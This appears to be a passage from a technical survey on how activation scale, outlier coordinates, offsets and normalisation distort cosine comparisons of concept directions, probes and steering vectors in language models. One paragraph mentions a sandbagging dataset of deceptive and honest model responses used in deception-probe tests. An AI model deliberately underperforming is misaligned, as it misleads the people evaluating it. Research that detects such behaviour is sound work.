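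In a made-up example, δ is (1, 5), the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 25, and λ is 25. The probe's weights are then proportional to (1, 2.6). If the activations become ten times as long and λ stays at 25, the weights are proportional to (4, 1). The cosine between the two probes is 0.57, although only the scale of the activations changed.

Logistic regression with a squared penalty depends on c in the same way. The average within-class variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so the researchers set λ as a multiple of this average in each model. Scale differs less within one model, but an eightfold growth in norm between two layers still has the same effect as making the penalty 64 times weaker.

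### One coordinate can decide the result

The cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A coordinate contributes a lot if both vectors have large values there. To see how much one outlier coordinate can do, separate it from the rest. Let the ordinary parts of a and b each have length 1 and a cosine of ρ with each other, and let the outlier coordinate have the values p and q. Then

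cos(a, b) = (ρ + pq) / √((1 + p²)(1 + q²))

The table applies this formula to made-up values.

| Ordinary parts | Outlier values | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 3 and 3 | 0.90 |
| Identical | 3 and −3 | −0.80 |
| Identical | 3 and 0 | 0.32 |

In the first row, the outlier inflates the similarity. The two directions have nothing in common in their ordinary coordinates, but the outlier adds 9 to a dot product that would otherwise be 0, and each vector's squared length is 10. In the second row, the ordinary parts are identical, but the outlier subtracts 9 from the dot product and makes the directions look opposed.

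An outlier value of 3 is easy to reach in a long vector. If the ordinary part has length 1 and is spread over 4,096 coordinates, a typical coordinate has a value of 1/64, so an outlier of 3 is about 190 times the typical value. Even an outlier of 1, or 64 times the typical value, gives two otherwise perpendicular directions a cosine of 0.50.

In the last row of the table, only one direction has a large value in the outlier coordinate. The outlier adds nothing to the dot product but lengthens one of the vectors, so the cosine shrinks towards 0. This can happen when a coordinate varies a lot at one token position and little at another, as coordinate 788 does in Llama-3.1-8B. The same effect could produce a result like that of the hallucination study, where directions had a cosine of 0.85 within TruthfulQA but at most 0.154 between datasets. An outlier about 5.6 times as long as the rest of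 one direction would lower 0.85 to 0.15. It is unknown whether this happened in that study, and the poor probe transfer between those datasets suggests that at least part of the disagreement was real.

Some researchers report the absolute value of the cosine because the sign depends on which class they label as positive. This makes deflation harder to spot. The −0.80 in the table becomes 0.80, which looks like strong agreement and is close to the true value only by coincidence.

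### The diagnosis in older models

The effect became clear in transformers through research on anisotropy, the average cosine between the activations of two randomly chosen tokens. This average would be about 0 if activations pointed equally in all directions. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that it was high in several language models, and that in the last layer of GPT-2 the activations of almost any two tokens pointed in nearly the same direction.

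In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to cosine similarity. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split each pair's cosine into one term per coordinate. They did this for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four early transformers with 768 coordinates, and for Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

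They also tested whether the same few coordinates determined which pairs looked similar. This is a separate question, because a coordinate with a large but constant value raises every cosine without changing the order of the pairs much. They removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines, and calculated r², the share of the variance in the original cosines that the new ones explained. The table gives results for some late layers.

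| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 accounted for over 99% of the average cosine. In BERT, removing one coordinate changed the cosines so much that the new values explained only 5% of the variance in the original ones. With five coordinates removed, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Most of the anisotropy therefore came from a few coordinates.

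For concept directions, the r² results matter more than the average cosine. Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels a coordinate that has the same large value in every example, but it is less reliable at cancelling one that varies a lot between examples, because the positive and negative examples will usually differ in that coordinate by chance or for some reason unrelated to the concept.

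The outliers also distorted an earlier conclusion about context. Ethayarajh compared activations of the same word in different sentences and found that, in late layers, they were hardly more similar than activations of random words, which suggested that little information about the word's identity remained. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the comparison without the top five coordinates, activations of the same word were consistently more similar to each other than to those of random words in all layers.

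They then checked whether the coordinates that dominate the cosine also dominate the model's behaviour. In the last four layers, they set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The dominant coordinates often affected the predictions more than ordinary ones, but their effect was far smaller than their share of the cosine would suggest.

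This result doesn't directly apply to all later models. Llama 2 7B, for example, relies on its massive activations, but only as constants. A cosine between concept directions depends on how activations differ between examples, and the model apparently doesn't need its massive activations to vary in this way.

The outlier coordinates mostly tracked position and punctuation. Many had distinctive values at the first token of the input or at full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, first tokens from different inputs had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

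### Variance shares in newer models

Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the activation variance the largest coordinate accounts for in more recent models. The share was 59% in Qwen2.5-7B (coordinate 458), 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. In a model with 4,096 equally variable coordinates, each would account for 0.02%.

A coordinate with a large share of the variance can affect a mean-difference direction even when it has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the variances of all coordinates within each class add up to 100, and one coordinate accounts for 59 of that. (These numbers are made up, except for the 59% share.) With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the two class means would typically differ in this coordinate by √(2 × 59/100), or about 1.1, by chance. If the real difference between the classes has length 1, the chance difference in this one coordinate is slightly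 larger than the real difference.

This can raise or lower the cosine between contexts, depending on the texts. If an analyst puts the same statements into two prompt formats, an accidental difference between the true and false statements will probably have the same sign in both formats and inflate the cosine. If each context uses different statements, the signs may or may not match, so the cosine can move in either direction.

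In Qwen2.5-7B, two mean-difference directions, labelled "ethics" and "moral", had an absolute cosine of 0.90. Reblitz-Richardson treats them as distinct directions that the outlier coordinate has made nearly parallel. If their ordinary parts were perpendicular, about 90% of each vector's squared length would have to lie in the outlier coordinate to produce this cosine (first row of the earlier table).

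That is possible, but the cosine alone doesn't prove it. Ethics and morality are closely related, so the directions should be somewhat similar even without an outlier. Recomputing the cosine without coordinate 458 would show how much similarity remains. The cosine to expect by chance is also unclear, because random directions with the same covariance as the activations can be nearly parallel.

Removing one coordinate might not be enough either. The participation ratio of the same kind of activations was 1.0 in Qwen and 1.5 in Llama, compared with 43 in OLMo. A ratio of 1.0 means that nearly all the variance lies along a single axis, but coordinate 458 holds only 59% of the variance in Qwen. A ratio of 1.5 requires an axis with around 80% of the variance, and Llama's largest coordinate holds only 32%. If the figures describe the same activations, several outlier coordinates must rise and fall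 together, as massive activations do.

These measurements come from one research programme by a single author, Reblitz-Richardson, who leaves replication by other groups to future work. They cover three models from three families, enough to show that the problem varies greatly between models but too few to show how common it is. The low share in OLMo is consistent with the finding that OLMo 2 7B has no massive activations.

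Outliers could also contribute to low cosines between layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked the mean-difference directions of 17 concepts through 29 base models. He divided the layers into regions, each around a local peak in class separation. Between the first and last layer of a concept's main region, the absolute cosine averaged 0.285. Estimation noise alone would have given about 0.970, so Henry concludes that the direction really rotates.

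The noise estimate rules out sampling error, but a change in the scale of one coordinate would be just as reproducible as a change in content. By the earlier formula, if an outlier coordinate is 3 at one layer and 0 at the other, the cosine is 0.32 even when all other coordinates are identical. Such an outlier is unlikely to explain the result in all 29 models, since their outliers differ so much. Measuring each coordinate's contribution to the cosine would show which models it does explain.

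### An offset cancels only if both classes share it

A chat template that adds the same vector to every activation leaves δ unchanged. But if it adds b₊ on average to the positive examples and b₋ to the negative ones, then

δ′ = δ + (b₊ − b₋)

The two averages can differ even when the offset is constant, because a larger share of one class may have it. Suppose a dataset mixes plain statements with chat prompts, and the chat prompts have an offset of length 50. If 60% of the true statements but only 40% of the false ones are chat prompts, the mean-difference direction contains 20% of the offset, a vector of length 10. If the truth-related part has length 5, the offset accounts for 80% of the squared length.

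If a second dataset has the same imbalance as this one, the cosine between the two measured directions is 100/125 = 0.80, even if the truth directions are perpendicular to each other and to the offset. If the second dataset has the opposite imbalance and exactly the same truth direction, the cosine is (25 − 100)/125 = −0.60. All these numbers are made up. An outlier coordinate causes errors of the same form, but an offset can spread over thousands of coordinates without any of them standing out.

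The sandbagging dataset from the deception tests has an extreme imbalance of this kind, because its deceptive and honest responses mostly answer questions from different sources. A mean-difference direction computed from it would include almost all of the offset between the two sources. Computing δ within each source and averaging the results would avoid this, but each source has either very few deceptive responses or very few honest ones.

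### Long activations count for more in a mean

In a class mean, an example whose activation has twice the norm has twice the influence. Two contexts can therefore give different concept directions if different examples have the largest norms in each.

Suppose half of the statements concern cities and half concern arithmetic, and truth has a separate direction for each topic. If all activations have the same norm in context A, the two topics contribute equally and δ is proportional to (1, 1). If the arithmetic activations have three times the norm of the city activations in context B, δ is proportional to (1, 3). The cosine between the two δ vectors is 0.89, even though each statement's activation has the same direction u in both contexts. A factor of 10 would lower the cosine to 0.77. These made-up factors are large for the last prompt token in Llama and Qwen models, where norms usually vary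 by less than 15%, but a factor of 3 is plausible in Gemma-2-9B-it.

A difference in norm between the two classes distorts the comparison more, because the shared part of the activations no longer cancels. Suppose all activations have a common component of length 100 and the positive ones are 5% longer on average. Then δ contains a component of length 5 along the shared direction, whatever the concept is. If the same thing happens in a second context with a similar shared direction, the two concept directions will look similar.

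The previous section's example of transfer on length alone has this structure. The mean-difference directions in its two contexts are (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2), where the first coordinate reflects length and the other two reflect the concept. Their cosine is 0.80, although the concept parts are perpendicular. A confound such as length can therefore produce both good probe transfer and a high cosine, so one doesn't confirm the other.

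### Mean differences and probe weights err in opposite ways

Rescaling a single coordinate changes the two kinds of concept direction in opposite ways. If coordinate i becomes k times as large in every example, the difference between the class means in that coordinate also becomes k times as large, so δᵢ becomes kδᵢ. An unpenalized probe's weight wᵢ becomes wᵢ/k, which keeps the probe's scores the same now that the input is k times as large.

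A made-up example shows the effect on the cosine. In context A, δ and w are both (1, 1). In context B, the second coordinate is ten times as large.

| | Context A | Context B | Cosine between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | (1, 10) | 0.77 |
| Probe weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) | 0.77 |

Both cosines fall to 0.77, one because the mean difference now lies almost entirely along the stretched coordinate, and the other because the probe gives that coordinate almost no weight. Within context B, the cosine between the mean difference and the probe weights is only 0.20. Comparing a mean difference from one study with probe weights from another can therefore give a low cosine even when both describe the same concept in the same model.

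Each kind of direction has its own weakness, and for mean differences it is coordinates with large variance. Suppose the outlier coordinate from the first table, where the difference is 3, has a variance of 100, while the ordinary part has a variance of 1. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the probe divides each difference by its variance, so its weight is 3/100 = 0.03 on the outlier and 1 on the ordinary part. The cosine between two such probes is then close to 0 when the ordinary parts are perpendicular and close to 1 when they are identical, as it should be.

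Coordinates with very small variance can distort probe weights. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the class means differ in it by 0.001, the probe's weight there is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, ten times the weight on the ordinary part. Yet a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation could easily be chance with 250 examples per class. If the same chance difference occurs in both contexts, two otherwise perpendicular probes have a cosine of 0.99. A difference of 0.001 would barely affect the mean-difference direction.

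A penalty adds λ to every variance, which stops the smallest variances from producing huge weights. It also moves the probe towards the mean difference, where large coordinates can dominate the cosine. Real probes usually lie between the unpenalized probe and the mean difference, so how scale affects their cosine depends on λ.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that, for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, directions at the probe end of the range had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For an unpenalized probe under the formula above, multiplying the weights by the covariance of the activations gives back the direction of δ, so the low cosines don't mean that the model has two directions for each concept.

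Gemma's mean differences separated the classes especially poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, so most of their length must lie along directions that carry little information about the concept. Because Gemma's activations are so large, a few outlier coordinates could be responsible, but an unrelated difference spread over many coordinates would have the same effect.

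The experiment also appears to include a case of deflation. The researchers used a linear map, fitted on neutral text, to carry sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. For directions near the probe end, the cosine with Gemma's own direction was about 0.20. It rose to 0.50 and 0.64 further along the range, then fell to −0.17 and −0.02 for the pure mean difference. Adding the carried mean differences to Gemma's activations still shifted its predictions towards positive words about 70% as strongly as adding Gemma's own, even though the last two cosines, taken at face value, would mean that the models have unrelated or slightly opposed directions for sentiment.

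Results for a third concept, whether the model can't answer a question, are even harder to reconcile with a literal reading of the cosine. The mean difference carried over from Llama had a cosine of +0.56 with Gemma's own mean difference, and the one from Qwen had a cosine of −0.36. Both made Gemma decline to answer more of the questions it would have got wrong with low confidence. The increase was 10 percentage points with the direction from Llama and 7 with the one from Qwen, compared with 1 point for a random direction with the same side effects on neutral text. The direction from Qwen had a small positive cosine with Gemma's probe, though, of about 0.11.

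These comparisons are between models rather than contexts, and errors in the linear map may have lowered some of the cosines. But such errors don't readily explain why the sign changes only at the mean-difference end, since all the directions went through the same map. The large uninformative component of Gemma's mean difference is a better explanation, and it could also distort comparisons between two contexts within Gemma.

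### The length of a mean difference

Because cosine discards length, researchers sometimes use the length of δ separately, as a measure of how strongly a model represents a concept. That length combines the scale of the activations with the agreement among examples. Suppose the data consist of matched pairs, such as the same question with two different answers, and Dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i. The mean-difference vector is the average of all the Dᵢ, and its length is

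‖δ‖ = (average length of Dᵢ) × (average cosine between Dᵢ and δ)

where the second average gives longer differences more weight. A length of 3 could therefore come from differences of length 3 that all point the same way, or from differences of length 30 with an average cosine of 0.1. If activations are eight times as long at a late layer as at an early one, ‖δ‖ is also eight times as long, even if the examples agree no better.

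Braun measured the agreement on its own, as the unweighted average cosine between each pair's difference and δ. Across 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, higher agreement predicted that adding δ to the activations would change the model's behaviour more reliably. This measure doesn't depend on the lengths of the individual differences, but pairing the examples differently changes it, even though δ stays the same. It's also slightly above 0 even without any agreement, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. With 250 differences, the default sample size in the thesis, the value is 1/√250, or about 0.06, if the differences are perpendicular and equal in length.

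An outlier coordinate can also raise this measure. If most pairs have a large difference of the same sign in one coordinate, their difference vectors point in roughly the same direction, even if their other coordinates vary.

Henry instead divides the length of δ by the total spread within the classes:

S = ‖δ‖ / √(½(V₊ + V₋))

V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the positive and negative examples, summed over all coordinates. Multiplying all activations by the same factor leaves S unchanged, so the growth of norms with depth doesn't affect it. But one coordinate with a large variance can dominate the denominator. If it accounts for 59% of the total variance and the classes don't differ in it, leaving it out would make S 1.56 times as large. S can therefore fall at a layer where an outlier coordinate appears and rise again where it disappears, even if the concept doesn't change. Since Henry uses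 the peaks and dips of S to divide the layers into regions, such an outlier could shift the layers at which he compares directions.

S is also much smaller than d′, because d′ divides only by the spread along δ. For 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, the total spread is 64 times the spread along δ, so a d′ of 2 corresponds to an S of about 0.03. A probe can therefore separate two classes well even when S is low.

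## Remedies that rescale or recentre whole activation vectors

Four common remedies drop, rescale or shift whole activation vectors before a comparison. They address different parts of the formula h′ = c·s·D h + b, where c is a factor common to all vectors, s varies by example, D holds a separate factor for each coordinate, and b is an offset. None corrects D, and each can damage a comparison that was already sound.

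| Remedy | Formula | What it removes | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding sink tokens | Keep only tokens with r ≤ τ · median(r) | Massive activations in averages and variances | Drops ordinary tokens where norms vary widely |
| Dividing by a typical norm | h / r_A, where r_A is the median norm in context A | c | Shrinks the concept if the extra norm came from an offset |
| Unit length | u = h / ‖h‖ | c and s | Spreads the variation of an outlier coordinate to all the others |
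| Centring | h − μ_A, where μ_A is the mean activation in context A | b | Shifts the scores if the contexts contain different shares of positives |

### Excluding sink tokens

Sink tokens hold almost no information about the text, so leaving them out loses little, but finding them all is harder. The usual shortcut is to drop the first token of every text, which works in only some models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the activation variance lay along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. At the middle layer of ten models from before 2025, the share was between 70% and 99.9%. Dropping the first position lowered the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, where other positions presumably carry massive activations too.

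A few missed tokens can have this effect. Suppose ordinary tokens have norm 1 and average to zero, and one token in 1,000 has norm 100. The direction of that rare token then accounts for about 91% of the variance.

Excluding tokens whose norm exceeds a threshold, such as five times the median, removes sink tokens at any position. But it may also discard ordinary tokens in a model like Gemma-2-9B-it, where norms vary widely even at the last prompt token. It can also exclude different tokens in each context, such as the final full stop of a bare statement but not the same full stop inside a chat. An analyst who takes the statement's activation at that full stop has to choose another position in both contexts, because excluding the token would remove the example.

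Delisle and Tan used a different remedy. They subtracted the first principal component v from every activation:

h − (v·(h − μ)) v

They then trained sparse autoencoders on the remainder and added the component back to the output. Before this change, an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. In the affected models, only 4% to 39.5% of the autoencoders' 50 most important features recurred in another training run, compared with 73% to 99.5% after the change. To compare contexts, an analyst would not add the component back. Leaving it out also deletes any information about the concept along v, so it is riskier than dropping sink tokens when both are possible.

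### Dividing by a typical norm

Dividing all activations in a context by their median norm removes a scale factor they share, such as the growth of norms with depth. This does not change cosines or the AUROC within a context, since neither depends on that factor. It helps with quantities that depend on absolute scale, such as a frozen threshold, a projection plotted across layers or the penalty used to train a probe.

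Dividing a text's activations by their median norm is safer than dividing by their mean norm, which a single outlier can inflate. If ordinary tokens have norm 1 and the first token has norm 100, the mean norm is 10.9 in a text of 10 tokens and 1.99 in a text of 100. Dividing by the mean would give ordinary tokens in the longer text about 5.5 times the norm of those in the shorter one, although their norms were equal before rescaling.

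Dividing activations by their context's typical norm distorts the comparison when the extra norm comes from an offset. In the made-up GLM example, an offset raised the norm from 100 to 250, but the difference between the class means kept its length of 5. Division would change that length to 0.05 in the context without the offset and 0.02 in the context with it, so the concept would appear 2.5 times weaker in the second. Centring each context before measuring its typical norm avoids this.

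Comparisons between models need this kind of adjustment because absolute norms depend heavily on the architecture. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports extremely large differences in mean norm between small Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma models and concludes that the raw values aren't comparable.

### Steering strength as a fraction of the norm

Steering experiments, which add a concept vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour, face the same problem. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined it in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a vector d for each concept, such as Paris, by subtracting the mean activation on neutral sentences from the mean on sentences about the concept. They then scaled it to a fixed fraction k of the layer's norm:

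h′ = h + k ‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

Without this scaling, steering seemed to work better in larger models. With the same raw coefficient at the same relative depth in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, steering raised the probability of the target word more in each larger model. But the length of d ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the activation norm, so the same coefficient made the intervention more than twice as strong in some models as in others.

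But units alone don't explain the trend. The ratio of d to the norm rose and fell as model size increased, so it is an unlikely cause of a steady rise. Wu and colleagues also ran a factor analysis with 24 concepts, measuring how much steering raised the log-probability of the target concept relative to a control, such as Paris relative to Tokyo. They tested raw and norm-based units, each with either a fixed layer and strength or a layer and strength chosen on separate concepts. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. With raw units and fixed settings, the effect grew by 0.22 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.62). With norm-based units and chosen settings, it grew by 0.31 (−2.87 to 4.05).

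Wu and colleagues conclude that the original trend came from a combination of raw units, the way they measured the effect, and the fixed layer and strength, and that correcting any one of these removes it. The factor analysis doesn't establish this for units, because all four combinations use the corrected measure of the effect. The estimated slope also wasn't smaller with norm-based units. Their main analysis, with more prompts per concept, gave a slope of 0.31 and an interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate real trend is still possible.

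Testing only one steering strength can mislead, even when strengths are expressed in comparable units. The steering effect rose with the strength k, peaked at a low to middle value, and then fell as the intervention began to disrupt the model's output. The effect also depended strongly on the layer. Steering worked best at about 80% of the model's depth in every Qwen3 model, while the researchers had first picked two-thirds by hand.

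### Does unit length discard content?

Setting every activation to length 1 removes differences in norm between examples as well as between contexts, so it would erase any information about a concept that the norm held. Aparin and Gaintseva checked for such information with their separate probes on raw activations, unit-length activations and the norm alone. The table gives the probes' accuracies on TruthfulQA.

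| Model | Raw | Unit length | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6% | 74.0% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 80.4% | 80.6% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% |

Across all seven models and four datasets, rescaling activation vectors to unit length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes that used only the norm scored between 45% and 58%.

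The upper end of that range probably reflects some real signal. Cho and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.61 for the norm on TruthfulQA in Llama-3.2-1B. For two Gaussian classes of equal size, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 58%, close to the 56.2% in the table. The norm therefore seems to carry a little information on this dataset, but probes on unit-length vectors lose no accuracy, so the direction u must contain enough of the same information.

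Gemma provides the strictest test of scaling vectors to unit length because its norms vary so much. In the Llama and Qwen models, this scaling mostly divides every vector by a similar number. Scaling neither harmed nor improved Gemma's probes, which suggests that uneven norms are not the reason its raw probes were much weaker than those of the other large models on every dataset.

The four datasets cover only truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two for sentiment. Each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the results don't show whether scaling activations to unit length helps probes transfer to other datasets.

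The norm also affects what a model generates, even when it carries little information about the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations until their cosine with a concept direction reached a chosen value, then changed only their length. At a cosine of 0.7, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 152 times its normal level with the original length, but 84 times with vectors 20% longer. The effect on the steered concept varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths they tried. At a cosine of 0.3, perplexity was about 1.7 times its normal level at both lengths, so length mattered only for strong interventions.

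They suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for information other than the concept. In a pre-norm model, though, normalization removes this length before the next sublayer uses the vector. The benefit may instead arise because later updates change a longer vector's direction less. In either case, unit length is safer for reading a concept than for changing the model's activations.

### Concepts that the norm may encode

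Activation norm may reflect, among other things, whether a model is reasoning step by step. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with answers that included an explicit chain of reasoning, using the same questions for both. In the Qwen3 models they plotted, norms were consistently higher during reasoning, and the gap widened in later layers and at later tokens.

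They also trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and picked out features that were more active during reasoning. In four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the norm had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 with these features' activity. But they computed these correlations across layers, and norms usually grow with depth. Larger norms alone can increase the features' activity, so a high correlation doesn't show that the norm tracks reasoning within a layer. The norm's correlation with the uncertainty of the model's next-word predictions was lower, at 0.52 to 0.67, but they computed it over only the last quarter of the layers, where differences in depth matter less.

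In another experiment, suppressing tokens with large activation norms in the layers that seemed most involved in reasoning reduced performance more than suppressing random tokens did. This suggests that these tokens matter, but not that the norm carries the information, since the activation's direction could carry it instead.

*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* warns against treating the norm as a measure of uncertainty, since a model with a large norm doesn't necessarily make uncertain predictions. This conclusion comes from comparing different models, so norm and uncertainty could still be correlated within one model, but no fixed norm value can be used to identify a model as uncertain.

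Even if reasoning raises the norm, rescaling activations to unit length may not remove the evidence of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues explain the higher norm by assuming that reasoning adds a component nearly perpendicular to the rest of the activation. In a hypothetical example, adding a perpendicular component of length 50 to an activation of length 100 raises the norm to 112 and turns the activation by 27°. Rescaling to unit length removes the 12% increase in norm but keeps the turn. It would remove all the evidence only if reasoning lengthened the activation without changing its direction.

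Removing the higher norm makes sense when comparing truth directions between reasoning and direct answers, where it is a nuisance, but in a study of reasoning itself it may be part of the effect. Similarly, Lee and colleagues detected hallucinations from summaries of norms across layers, and setting every layer's activation to length 1 would make all of those summaries identical.

### How unit length can add a confound

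Scaling activation vectors to length 1 doesn't make their corresponding parts equally long. Suppose the ordinary coordinates of every activation have a combined length of 10, and a single outlier coordinate varies between 50 and 150 for reasons unrelated to the concept. When the outlier is 50, the norm is √(10² + 50²) ≈ 51, so the ordinary part has length 10/51 ≈ 0.196 after division. When the outlier is 150, the ordinary part has length 0.067. Normalization has made the length of the ordinary part vary by a factor of almost three, although it was originally the same in every example.

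Dividing by the norm can degrade a probe that works on the raw activations. Suppose the probe reads one coordinate, which is 6 for positive examples and 4 for negative ones, and ignores the outlier coordinate. On raw activations it ranks every pair correctly. After division, a positive example with an outlier of 150 scores 0.040, while a negative one with an outlier of 50 scores 0.078. If half of each class has each outlier value, AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. The same can happen between contexts if the outlier is typically 50 in one and 150 in the other.

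Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the model's own RMSNorm does the same to tokens with massive activations, so the ordinary part of such a token is also small in the next sublayer's input, apart from the effect of the gain γ. Scaling to unit length therefore represents that input fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how much information the residual stream contains.

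Rescaling vectors to unit length can also turn a harmless offset into a difference in direction. In the first worked example of an offset, the true and false statements were (4, 3) and (3, 4) in one context and (14, 3) and (13, 4) in the other, so the difference between them was (1, −1) in both. After rescaling, the difference is (0.20, −0.20) in the first context and about (0.02, −0.08) in the second, and these two directions are about 30° apart. Centring each context before rescaling prevents this. But centring brings some examples close to zero, and dividing them by their small norm magnifies their noise.

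Scaling activations to unit length is most useful as a check alongside the raw result. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used it this way in *Double Trouble*, a study of how learning a second language changes a model's English concepts. They trained 40 small models on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages, and aligned their activations with a rotation fitted on 3,000 common English words. They then projected 1,000 other English concepts onto 50 contrasts, such as red versus white, and measured how much the projections differed between models.

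The differences were largest in the middle layers. Longer vectors give larger projections, so changes in norm with depth could have produced this peak. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with unit-length vectors, and again with projections standardized on neutral English words. The peak stayed in the middle layers both times, so vector length alone doesn't explain its location, though an outlier coordinate could still affect its size.

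### Subtracting a mean

Centring removes the offset between contexts, but the result depends on which examples go into the mean. Subtracting a mean over general text at each layer, such as the one Lawson and colleagues computed from 10 million tokens, removes what most text at that layer has in common but leaves whatever a particular dataset or chat template adds. Subtracting a separate mean for each dataset or template removes that too, along with anything else its examples share.

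The pool of tokens used to compute the mean must not contain sink tokens, because they can make centring add the kind of shared component it is meant to remove. Suppose a text has 99 ordinary tokens of norm 1 and one sink token of norm 100, all perpendicular to one another. The mean then has a component of length 1 along the sink direction. Subtracting it gives every ordinary token a component of −1 along that direction, which raises the cosine between any two ordinary tokens from 0 to about 0.5.

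Differences in the share of positive examples cause another problem. If a fraction π of the examples in a context are positive, the mean activation is

μ = m + (π − ½) δ,

where m is the midpoint between the class means and δ is the mean-difference vector. With equal classes, centring moves the midpoint to zero. Otherwise, it also subtracts part of the concept.

In a made-up example, a probe trained on balanced data gives positive examples a mean score of 1 and negative ones a mean of −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. Its threshold is 0. The target context has no offset, but 90% of its examples are positive. Without centring, accuracy is 97.7%. The mean score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so centring lowers the class means to 0.2 and −1.8. The probe still classifies almost all the negatives correctly, but only 66% of the positives, and overall accuracy falls to about 69%.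 AUROC stays at 0.998 because every score shifts by the same amount.

Subtracting the midpoint between the class means would avoid the error, but it requires labels in the target context. Without labels, the safest approach is to use the same content in both contexts. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) read the activations of 5,000 nouns in eight models, using four methods that ranged from natural sentences to task instructions. Directions shared by all words can dominate the cosine, so before computing cosines they subtracted the mean over all 5,000 nouns, separately for each model, layer and method. Every method used the same nouns, so differences in word mix couldn't distort the means.

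### Centring within questions and clusters

Some truth-probe studies subtract the mean of a much smaller group, the different answers to one question. If each question has one true and one false answer, the classes are balanced, and the subtraction removes the question's topic without favouring either class. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat in a comparison of about 1,500 probes trained on 18 datasets.

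Subtracting each question's mean activation clearly improved probes based on principal component analysis, which picks the direction of greatest variance without using labels. Without the subtraction, that direction may well reflect the topic. Logistic regression, which uses labels and can learn to ignore the topic, improved much less. Mean-difference directions didn't change at all, because the difference between two class means equals the average difference within the pairs. For most datasets, a probe's score depended on whether it ranked the true answer above the false one for the same question. An offset shared by both answers can't affect this score, which may be another reason logistic regression improved so little.

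When an analyst doesn't know which contexts a dataset contains, a clustering algorithm can look for them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, applied this idea to contrast pairs, which are two versions of a prompt that end in opposite answers. An earlier method subtracted one mean from all prompts with a positive ending and another from all those with a negative ending. Cluster-Norm does this separately within each cluster c, and also divides by the standard deviation:

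h̃⁺ = (h⁺ − μ_c⁺) / σ_c⁺

The method clusters the average of the two activations in each pair. Averaging cancels most of the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so the clusters should reflect topic or wording rather than truth. If it clustered single activations, some clusters might contain only true answers, and subtracting the cluster mean would remove the concept itself.

Laurito and colleagues tested Cluster-Norm on film reviews, adding one random word to half of the prompts and a different one to the other half. In Mistral-7B, two unsupervised probes had accuracies of 0.53 and 0.51 with the earlier normalization, barely better than guessing. With Cluster-Norm, they reached 0.77 and 0.81. A supervised probe reached 0.94, so the sentiment was readable in the activations.

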